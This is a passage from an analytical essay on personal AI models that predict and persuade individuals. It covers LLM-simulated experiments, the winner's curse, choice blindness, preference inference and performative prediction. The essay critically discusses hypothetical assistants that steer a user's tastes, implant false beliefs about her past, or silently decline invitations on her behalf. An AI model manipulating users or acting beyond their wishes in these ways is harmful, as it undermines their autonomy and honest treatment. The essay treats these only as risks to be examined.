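In the framing experiment, the models reproduced the human effect fairly well but gave almost no information about which people differed from the average. They were best at telling people apart in the proportion dominance experiment, but got the direction of the effect wrong. The models also reversed the sunk-cost effect, as Toubia and colleagues had noticed when they released the data. Toubia and colleagues also reported that the models all rated a physician's decision to operate favourably, whichever version of the case they received, while people's ratings differed between versions.

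The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. With a correlation that low, adding unlimited predictions to a study of 1,000 people would help less than adding one participant. With the highest correlation, 0.260, it would help as much as adding about 72 participants. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.32 for predictions to make up for losing a tenth of the participants, and none of the 12 experiments reached that level.

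These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, and many of the tasks had no obvious connection with the participants' profiles. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that should have suited personal models better. The test was about how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, so a person's party bears directly on the answer. They tried six LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, and several kinds of profile. Newer models and richer profiles improved some aspects of performance but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data required.

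In Ana's case, even a high correlation would show only that a model can predict who is more inclined than others to accept a job abroad after reading a given message, not whose inclination the message changed. Researchers who want to predict that change usually start from a real experiment. The economists Medina and Pagel used a trial that sent text messages encouraging 3.1 million bank customers to save, and trained an algorithm on the results to predict how much each customer would respond. Among customers with credit card debt, those with the highest predicted response saved 5.7% more, about $62 a month. The algorithm could learn the effects of the messages because the trial data contained them. A record of Ana's messages and purchases mostly shows what she did, without showing what she would have done otherwise.

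### Why the best message looks better than it is

Testing many messages also tends to exaggerate the effect of the highest-scoring one, even if the model's errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose the assistant tests 1,000 messages, none of which has any effect on Ana, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or about 6.5 points. The "best" message will therefore appear to raise the chance that Ana reconsiders by about 6.5 points.

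This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, grows with the number of messages tested. With 10 useless messages, the best-scoring one would appear to gain about 3.1 points, with 100 about 5.0, and with 10,000 about 7.7.

Selection can still be worthwhile if some messages really are better than others. Suppose that the true effects also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the errors stay at 2. The best of 1,000 messages would now appear to gain about 7.2 points. Since only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from real differences (1² ÷ (1² + 2²)), its true effect would average about 1.4 points, compared with zero for a message picked at random. Dividing the forecast by five would therefore give a fair estimate, but an assistant would need data on real outcomes to work out that ratio, and it has none for Ana's decision about the job.

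Running each message many times reduces only the error that varies from run to run. If the LLM consistently overestimates how much Ana likes praise, every run will repeat the mistake, and the search will favour flattering messages. Related messages would share such errors, so 1,000 rewordings of ten ideas would inflate the winner's score by less than the calculation suggests. But an idea might then win because of an error that testing more rewordings would not reveal.

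It is sensible to check the result on another LLM. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* repeated its tests of advertising claims and mailers on a second LLM, with largely consistent results. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly agreed on the direction of the differences checked, but less on their size. However, LLMs learn from similar text, so they may agree because they share a bias. The profile matters too. When Zhu and colleagues removed the client profiles from a comparison of two contract revisions, one revision went from a lead of about 17 percentage points to a deficit of about 16. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing profiles may not account for the whole reversal.

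Kang examines a related danger in automated searches, where a program submits a candidate, receives a score and uses it to choose the next candidate. Kang proves that replacing human judges with simulated ones is equivalent to a change of audience, such as from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. The program must receive only the overall score, and the score must depend only on what the program submits. Ana's assistant would break the first condition, because it can identify whose model it is testing and inspect every reply. It could then fit its messages to quirks of the model that Ana doesn't share. Even when both conditions hold, a message that does well with the simulated judges may fail with the human ones.

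### Evidence from a bank and from smokers

Market Business News' *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* describes a September 2026 working paper by researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School on two field experiments with about 330,000 customers of a bank. The bank's existing models helped select the customers, and models built from the customers' account and spending data helped choose how to present a credit card or payroll-transfer offer to them. Conversions were 6% higher for credit cards and 25% higher for payroll transfers than with the bank's usual approach.

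Both figures are relative. If 40 in 1,000 customers had accepted the payroll offer under the usual approach, a 25% increase would mean 50 in 1,000. Ten more acceptances per thousand could be valuable to a bank, but they are little help in predicting how any one customer would respond.

The credit card result was only marginally statistically significant, so chance may explain it. The payroll result is more impressive, but customers in the personalised group received more varied messages, and the variety alone may have helped. A fairer comparison would add a third group that received the same mix of messages, but with each customer getting messages chosen for someone else. If that group did just as well, the personal models would have contributed nothing beyond variety. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors.

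These experiments are still the closest evidence here to what a custodial AI might do, because they measured what people did after a model helped choose a message for them. However, they measured the outcome the bank wanted. Medina and Pagel also checked for a cost to the customer, and found that those who saved more did not incur noticeably more credit card interest. A custodial AI would need similar checks before counting a message as successful.

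A study of smokers comes closer to an assistant's purpose, though it predicts ratings rather than behaviour. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or intended to within a month. Each rated 10 messages from a pool of 124. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, while others encouraged the reader to accept the craving without judging it. Each personal model had seven of a smoker's ratings in its prompt and predicted the other three.

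On a five-point scale, the best models predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for the quality of the content, 45% for help in coping with an urge, and 49% for help in quitting. LLMs that weren't given the person's earlier ratings reached 39% at most, and conventional statistical models 38%. When the researchers merged the ratings into positive, neutral and negative, accuracy rose to 66–75%.

The models do improve on the other methods, but they may learn from a smoker's seven earlier ratings only how generously that person rates everything, which would not help an assistant choose between messages. Comparing the models with a simple rule that repeats each person's usual rating would show how much more they capture. Han and colleagues cite evidence that messages people rate as effective tend to go with changes in belief, intention and sometimes smoking itself. Ratings are therefore a reasonable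 way to screen messages, but the study did not measure whether anyone quit.

### What the assistant could learn about Ana

Simulated experiments could give Ana's assistant a shortlist of messages by eliminating those that almost anyone would find confusing or offensive. This requires knowledge of people in general, which LLMs have. The experiments could also suggest what her decision depends on. If the simulated Ana accepts the job whenever the new city is a short flight from her parents, the assistant could ask the real Ana how much being close to them matters to her.

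For small, recurring decisions, the assistant could also test the model's suggestions on Ana herself. Suppose the model predicts that she would exercise more with evening reminders than with morning ones. With her agreement, the assistant could choose the time at random each day for two months and compare how often she exercised with each. Doctors use the same design, called an n-of-1 trial, to compare treatments in a single patient. The results would show whether the timing matters for Ana and how far to trust the model on similar questions.

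The job offer allows no such test, because Ana will decide about it only once. The simulated experiments would not reliably estimate how much a message would move her, and on present evidence they could not rank two sensible wordings with any confidence. If she changed her mind after reading the chosen message, the cause might still be something else, such as a bad night's sleep or a talk with a friend. If the assistant recorded the message as a success, it would add an untested assumption to her model, and the next round of experiments would start from it.

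## Can a model find preferences that a person does not know they hold?

Instead of persuading Ana, her assistant could tell her that she wants the job more than she realises. Her refusal letter would not disprove this, because the claim is about a preference she doesn't know she has. The claim could mean four different things, and whether it could be true and what evidence would support it depend on which one is meant.

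### Four meanings of "unknown preference"

Ana may have a stable pattern in her behaviour that she has never noticed. For example, her calendar might show that she cancels most plans with large groups but almost none with one or two friends. To establish that this reflects a preference she doesn't know she holds, the assistant would have to use the pattern to predict later cancellations and rule out other explanations, such as large gatherings falling on evenings when she works late. It would also have to ask Ana to guess the pattern before describing it, to find out whether she already knew.

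A preference that Ana denies is harder to establish. Suppose she says she doesn't care about status but applies only to famous firms. Famous firms also tend to pay well and advertise widely, so this alone is weak evidence that she wants status. Giving up pay or free time for a grander title would be stronger evidence. The assistant would also need to specify in advance what would count against its claim. If it treated her agreement as confirmation and her denial as self-deception, nothing she said could count against the claim.

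An informed preference is what Ana would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. He would not want the drink if he knew. Similarly, Ana may be refusing the job because she wrongly believes that the employer forbids working from home. The direct way to test this is to correct her mistake and see what she decides. Otherwise, the evidence is indirect, such as how she has responded to similar news before.

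Finally, Ana might come to like living abroad only because living there had changed her. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a smaller change of this kind. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so a film service that keeps recommending one type of film may bring a viewer's taste into line with its predictions. To forecast such a change in Ana, the assistant would need evidence about similar people who moved and others who stayed. Even if its forecast were correct, the assistant would not have discovered a preference she has now.

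### The case for discovery

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

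If people misjudge why they choose, a long record of their choices could reveal influences that they would never report. But the stockings study is better evidence for unnoticed influences than for hidden preferences. The shoppers did not secretly prefer things on the right-hand side of a table. An assistant that detected the pattern and began placing things on their right would be exploiting a quirk, not satisfying a preference.

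Informed-preference theories defend discovery in a different way, because they hold that what is good for people may be something they don't currently want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew both facts would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want.

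The theory asks what the informed Lonnie would want for his less informed self, because the informed Lonnie may not be thirsty at all. Michael Smith gave a related account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and later used the example of a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A perfectly rational player would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player might hit the winner if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave.

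A personal model seems well suited to this kind of theory. The assistant could add the missing facts to Ana's record, use the model to predict what an informed Ana would advise her actual self to do, and pass on the answer. The value of that answer would depend on whether the model responds to new facts as Ana would, and the simulated experiments give little reason to be confident that it does. Whether an informed preference would also justify interfering with her choice is a separate question.

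### Does the informed self speak for the actual one?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the required way. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some kinds of experience exclude others. Someone who has lived a hundred lives can't also know what it is like to have known only one. If the adviser experiences the lives in sequence, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel, and if the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it is unclear how the adviser could compare them.

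In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati added that absorbing so much information would change a person's character and concerns. The fully informed Ana might care about quite different things, and the actual Ana could reasonably ask why her informed self's wishes should determine what is good for her.

These objections are strong against a model said to represent an all-knowing Ana. They are weaker when she lacks only one fact about working from home, because learning it would not change her character and she could then confirm or reject the prediction herself. The more a claimed preference depends on information Ana could never take in, the weaker its connection to her.

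Many economists use a version of the informed self, treating a biased choice as an error that hides a person's true preferences and hoping to recover those preferences by removing the bias. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this assumes a rational chooser inside each person, with psychological flaws that interfere with its choices. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. They need not have made any mistake in reasoning. They may find whatever is in front of them more appealing, and perfect reasoning would not reveal which of the two they "really" prefer.

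Psychologists have long argued that people construct many of their preferences when someone asks about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. An assistant might therefore infer opposite preferences from the same personal model, depending on whether it had the model choose between the bets or price them, even if the model copied the person perfectly.

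In some cases there may be no preference to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options, such as a career in medicine and one in philosophy, can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. On her view, a person can commit to one of them and so create a new reason for choosing it. Villiger points out that behaviour hardly reveals such a commitment. Someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis next time too, as if they had always preferred it. An assistant that inferred a prior preference would overlook the point at which the choice was up to the person.

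### The man who eats cake every night

Even if a person had a definite preference, a perfect record of their behaviour would not be enough for the assistant to infer it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do.

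They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. The resulting behaviour, the policy π, specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer can learn how a person behaves, but has to infer both what the person wants and how they turn those wants into choices. For example, if Ben eats cake every night, at least four explanations fit his behavior.

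| Explanation | What Ben wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Picks what he wants most | Keeping cake in the house |
| Weak-willed health-seeker | To eat less sugar | Gives in when cake is near | Keeping cake out of the house |
| Creature of habit | Nothing in particular | Repeats a fixed routine | Nothing, since he has no wants to serve |
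| Perfect self-saboteur | To avoid cake | Picks what he wants least | Keeping cake out of the house |

Only the first two are plausible, and they call for opposite kinds of help. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would turn those wants into that behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can ignore the wants and produce the behaviour regardless. The theorem already assumes that the observer can predict the person perfectly, so making Ben's personal model more accurate would not solve the problem.

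The potential harm to Ben is large. Regret is the difference between the best result Ben could have had, judged by what he really wants, and the result the assistant gets for him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some set of wants that Ben's behaviour alone can't rule out and for which the regret is at least half the worst possible.

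Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the self-saboteur, even though that explanation looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to generate all of Ben's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation that Ben wants whatever he does, and acts on those wants, adds only a line or two to that description, so it is close to the minimum length. The same is true of the explanations in which he wants nothing or always acts against his wants.

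A realistic explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how strong each of Ben's weaknesses is and when it affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. Favouring simple explanations would therefore tend to select the rational cake-lover, or something even less plausible, over the conflicted person Ben's friends would recognise.

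This last step is a conjecture supported by arguments but not proved, and the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Simplicity has another problem even without the conjecture. For any explanation of Ben's choices, there is another that reverses both what he wants and how he chooses. The reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

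### What could separate the explanations

People judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An assistant could use these assumptions too, and an LLM has probably learned many of them from human writing, which is full of people explaining one another's conduct. But the assumptions vary between cultures and individuals, so the usual one may be wrong for Ben.

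One plausible assumption is that what people arrange when they are calm reflects their wants better than what they do when tempted. If Ben leaves cake off his morning shopping list and asks his partner to hide the cake tin, he seems to want to eat healthily, because someone happy to eat cake would have no reason to do either. This is good evidence only if the assumption holds. Somebody else might think that guilt about his weight drives Ben's morning choices and that only his evening choices reflect what he wants.

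Another approach is to assume that errors take a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. On that assumption, the assistant could observe what Ben does when the cake is in the freezer and takes two hours to thaw. If he stops eating it, impulse is a likely reason he ate it before, but if he still takes it out every afternoon, he probably likes cake.

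Data about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. She calls either way, but the first decision depends on the cards and the second on Bob's manner. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which it was, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. With a human being, researchers would first have to work out what the brain activity represents. Examining a personal model of Ben would not solve this problem, since the model's predictions need not rest on Ben's own reasons.

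The easiest way to get more data is to ask Ben. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalised adviser that models both who its user is now and who they aspire to be, and gives advice intended to narrow the gap. Lang would build both models from what people say about themselves as well as how they behave, because people can lack insight into themselves and behavioural data can be misread.

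But Ben's aspirations may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and they will change. Suppose he said in January that he wanted to lose weight, but by June he eats cake every night and says he no longer minds. He may have changed his values, or he may be excusing a lapse. An adviser then has to choose between holding him to his original values and following whatever he now says he values, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Lang proposes that the adviser raise the discrepancy with the user so they can reason it through together.

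### When telling people what they want changes what they want

That conversation is a less reliable test than it seems, because people sometimes accept and defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

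Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported suspecting afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They missed swaps between similar-looking faces no more often than swaps between dissimilar ones. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, while others gave reasons that fit their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

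People can overlook a switched choice with food and drink as well as with photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that supermarket customers had just chosen between. The customers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

For a custodial AI, it matters more whether the mistake lasts. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, who then chose again from the same pairs. People made the same choice 93.3% of the time without a swap and 56.6% of the time after one. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so most of these choices went to the face they had originally rejected.

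Participants also spent longer looking at a swapped face, and extra exposure might have made it more appealing. In a second experiment, 20 people saw swapped faces and another 20 spent ten seconds looking at faces they knew they had rejected. The first group repeated their original choice 61.6% of the time and the second 78.3%, so exposure doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

The design also avoids a flaw in older research on how choosing affects liking. In those studies, people rated objects, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. The chosen object's rating usually rose, but this could happen even if choosing had no influence, because the choice also reveals a preference that the first rating may have measured badly. According to *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, this artefact disappears if the choice doesn't reflect the person's preference.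 The card trick comes close to this, because the experimenter controls which face the person believes they chose.

Results on how long the change lasts are mixed. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. The swaps shifted ratings of the faces on the same day, but had no significant effect among the 25 people who rated them again about two weeks later. With so few people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

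Political opinions may be more open to lasting change, perhaps because people argue themselves into the new view. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, changes were still present about a week later and were most prominent among participants who could freely justify the false answers. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) also found lasting changes across two experiments, the first with 140 participants.

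*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) grants that some preferences are too firm to change, and that no psychological trick would make anyone favour a death sentence for themselves. Ana's view of a job she has thought about for weeks is probably firmer than a four-second judgement of a stranger's face. The source of the claim also matters. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people made choices that were in fact arbitrary. They came to like the chosen option more if they believed they had chosen it themselves, but not if they believed a computer had.

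An assistant that told Ana "I think you would enjoy living abroad" might therefore have little effect of this kind. Telling her "Your messages show that you have always wanted to live abroad" is closer to the experiments, because it invites her to accept a false belief about her past and then explain it. If she agrees, her agreement is poor evidence that the model was right, and explaining the desire may cause her to have it. A better test would ask for her view before revealing the prediction, and would include some preferences to which the model assigns a low probability. If she endorsed those just as readily, her agreement with the model's actual predictions would be weak evidence that they were correct.

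### Preferences on the far side of a change

Even a person with perfect self-knowledge cannot know some preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change people in two ways. An epistemic transformation teaches them what something is like, which they can learn only by living through it. A personal transformation changes what they value. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent. In a more fanciful example, a person's friends have all become vampires and recommend it, but they judge it with a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that people can't rationally make such a choice by imagining how much they would value each outcome.

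Villiger argues in the philosophy journal *Synthese* that a personal model can't fill the gap by learning from people who have already made the change, because the necessary data doesn't exist. In standard decision theory, a number for how much someone values an outcome has meaning only on that person's own scale, much as "70 degrees" is uninformative unless you know whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Two fixed points are enough to convert between temperature scales, but nobody has found two that would convert one person's values into another's.

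Verbal ratings are easier to collect. Researchers can ask parents how much they like parenthood on a seven-point scale and predict how someone with a given profile would answer. But people may understand the labels differently, the steps between them may not be equal, and liking is only part of what makes an outcome valuable. Inferring values from choices works less well, because people who made a transformative choice also didn't know which option was better for them when they chose.

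Villiger thinks more personal data doesn't solve the problem. A model might have a record of how many baby videos someone watches, but it needs a generalisation to connect the videos with parenthood. If the generalisation comes from other people, the model has only placed the person in a narrower group. If it comes from the person's own past, for example that they usually enjoy what they write about warmly, it isn't about parenthood. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle how much weight to give the person's present values against those they would later acquire, a moral question on which philosophers disagree.

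Villiger's argument is most persuasive against a model that claims to calculate the value of a new life for one individual, and less persuasive against rough forecasts. Doctors also predict from groups of similar patients, and a patient can reasonably use such a prognosis without mistaking it for knowledge of their own future. If most people in Ana's position who moved abroad were lonely for the first year, she would have good reason to take that into account. The argument is also weaker if Ana has already spent a year working in another country, because her record would include a similar experience and the move would be less transformative for her than for someone who has never left home.

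## Does being predicted reduce a person's autonomy?

Suppose Ana's assistant correctly predicts that she will refuse the job, but does not disclose the prediction or act on it. It is hard to say what she has lost by being predicted.

### The case that it does not

A friend who knows that Ana always orders fish doesn't make her order it. In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that anyone who knew a person's character and motives completely could predict their conduct as surely as a physical event. He saw no threat to freedom in this. People don't feel less free because those close to them are sure what they will do, and they sometimes resent being doubted. Ana would be hurt if an old friend wondered whether she might steal from him.

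Acting predictably can even express autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy requires people to examine their desires. Someone who has done this and settled on a few firm commitments will be easier to predict than someone who follows every mood. Mill uses "purpose" to mean a settled habit of willing, and quotes the poet Novalis, who calls character "a completely fashioned will".

Addicts are predictable too, so we can't infer much about a person's autonomy from predictability alone. Ana also wouldn't become more autonomous by making herself harder to predict. If she tossed a coin to decide about the job, no model could predict her choice better than chance, but the decision would be less her own.

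### The person who does the opposite

A prediction can affect Ana once she learns of it, because she can then defy it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) called a person "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they choose. Such a person can defeat an announced prediction by doing something else. Scriven argued that they can also defeat an unannounced one, provided they know everything the predictor knows and have time to work out the prediction themselves.

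In his proof, he assumes that the predictor's information implies a true prediction, for example that Ana will go to a party. Ana is contrary and has the same information, so she works out the prediction and stays at home. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption. Telling the predictor that Ana is contrary doesn't help, because she knows that the predictor knows this.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise, which is that Ana and the predictor can both finish their calculations. To predict Ana, the predictor must work out what she will calculate, and to defy the prediction, she must work out what the predictor will calculate, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given Ana, some predictor could in principle do enough to predict her, and for any given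 predictor, some Ana could do enough to defy the prediction. But Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both could finish against each other.

Their objection does not help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box that flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and red when someone feeds it "green". Anyone could build one, and nothing about it is random. Yet no amount of knowledge or computing power would let a predictor give the box a correct prediction, because the prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from prediction by something within it. An assistant that talks to Ana all day makes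 the second kind of prediction.

Most people are less contrary than the box, and a forecaster can sometimes allow for their reaction. Suppose Ana has an 80% chance of going to the party if she hears no forecast, and hearing a forecast of *p* changes the chance to 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the assistant announces 80%, the chance falls to 32%, and the forecast is badly wrong. If it announces 50%, the chance becomes 50%, and the forecast is right. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how scholars used this idea to answer the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought published economic forecasts would always invalidate themselves. A forecast that stays accurate after it is announced exists whenever people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. Ana's reactions would not meet this condition if she stayed at home for any forecast of 50% or more and went for anything lower.

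Secrecy therefore helps a predictor stay accurate. In the party example, the assistant can correctly forecast 80% if it keeps quiet, but only a less informative 50% if it speaks. Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions," but acting on them can reveal them. He describes an insurer who turns down a driver with a bad record, which reveals that the insurer expects another accident and may lead the driver to take more care. Scriven concludes that a predictor with secret data should hold off using it until the gain is very large. A custodial AI that followed this advice would say little about Ana's minor habits and save its model for decisions like the job offer, where she has most reason to want to know what it is doing.

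Scriven also applied the argument to God, who could foresee the choices of contrary people only by hiding his predictions or taking away their capacity to defy them. Omniscience would therefore limit his benevolence. An assistant faces a milder version of this conflict only if its goal is to predict accurately. A warning that Ana is about to miss her train succeeds if she leaves early, even though the prediction then turns out to be wrong.

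### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when making it or acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and deploy it, which changes the data they collect later.

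Suppose a film service predicts that Ana prefers thrillers to documentaries. Let the strength of her taste be the probability that she picks a thriller when offered one of each, and suppose it starts at 0.6. Each time the service serves her a thriller, her taste moves a tenth of the remaining way towards 1:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (1 − old strength)

The first thriller raises her taste to 0.64 and the second to 0.676. Each one shrinks the remaining distance to 1 by a tenth, so after ten rounds the distance is 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.14, and her taste is about 0.86. The accuracy of a model that always predicts "thriller" has risen from 60% to about 86%, although the model has learned nothing.

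The prediction could even have been wrong at first. If the service had predicted "documentary" and served those instead, the same rule would have raised the probability that she picks one from 0.4 to 0.79 in ten rounds, passing one half after two. The rate of a tenth is arbitrary, and a real viewer might tire of thrillers, which would make the prediction less accurate. But if exposure does strengthen a taste, we can't tell from a rising accuracy score whether the model has learned Ana's tastes or the service has changed them.

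*Performative Power* (2022) describes the incentive this creates. A firm can learn, by fitting its model to data about people's past behavior, or steer, by choosing the model that will have the smallest error after people have reacted to it. The best steering model never has a larger error than the learning model, because the firm chose it to minimize this error, and one way to do that is to make people more predictable. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample seem to confirm the predictions while the wider population defies them. Similarly, a model of Ana might accurately predict what she watches through the service but not what she watches with friends.

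Accuracy is also a poor goal in itself. Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, in a statistical sense, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. If Ana's assistant tells her that she will fail an exam and she stops studying because of it, the forecast may be accurate and still have harmed her.

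The best reply is that people's tastes always change in response to what others offer them. A friend who keeps playing jazz may teach Ana to love it, and few would call that a loss of autonomy, particularly if she is glad of it and could have left the room. In the film example, the service also changed her taste through the films it showed her, not by predicting her choices. Her taste would not have moved towards thrillers if the service had made its prediction but shown her a balanced selection, and it would have changed just as much if the service had picked thrillers at random and shown her ten in a row.

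However, believing that your choice has been predicted may affect it, even if the prediction isn't used to decide what you are shown. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1. Participants heard that Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the first study, 41% nevertheless took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined its contents. In the second, 42–45% did so with an AI and 15% with a random mechanism.

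Naito and Shirado suggest that these people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. That reasoning favours taking only Box B only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and participants in the second study estimated its accuracy at about 62%. At that accuracy, taking only Box B would earn $1.86 on average, and taking both boxes would earn $2.14. Some participants may have trusted the AI more than the average participant did, or felt that resisting it was pointless. Predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI in hypothetical scenarios such as a job interview.

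In a further study, which seems similar to the thriller example, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result of each. For half of them the system always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Most of this rise can be explained more simply than by the authority of AI. The experimenters acted on the predictions, so when the system always predicted "both", they always left Box B empty, and participants could learn that taking it alone paid nothing. The one-round studies are better evidence of harm from prediction itself, though they measured only small choices and the AI had made no real predictions.

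### Being held to one's past self

Every personal model is built from a record of what the person has done. Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the data industry, argues that people have a "right to the future tense". In The Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she describes this as the ability to project oneself into the future and so make it a meaningful part of the present.

Suppose Ana has turned down every invitation to speak in public for ten years, and her assistant begins declining new ones for her. If she has recently become curious about public speaking, she will never get the chance to accept. Her record will contain more refusals, none of them hers, and nothing in it will show that she has changed. In Raz's terms, she has lost an option, and she may not know it.

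Zuboff herself sees the harm mainly in intervention. She objects that companies have moved from monitoring behaviour to shaping it. She told The Intercept (2019) that they do this because they get the most predictive data by intervening in people's actions. Ana's case fits this account because the assistant didn't pass on her invitations. If it had predicted that she would refuse them but passed them on anyway, she could still have accepted.

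A forecast that Ana hears and believes can hold her back even if no one intervenes. If the assistant tells her that she has dropped every language course within a month and will drop the next one, she may not enrol. Mill had a similar worry about fatalists, who think their character is fixed and so see no point in trying to change it. He replied that a person's wish to change is one of the causes that shape their character. His main concern was that believing change is impossible could stop people from forming that wish.

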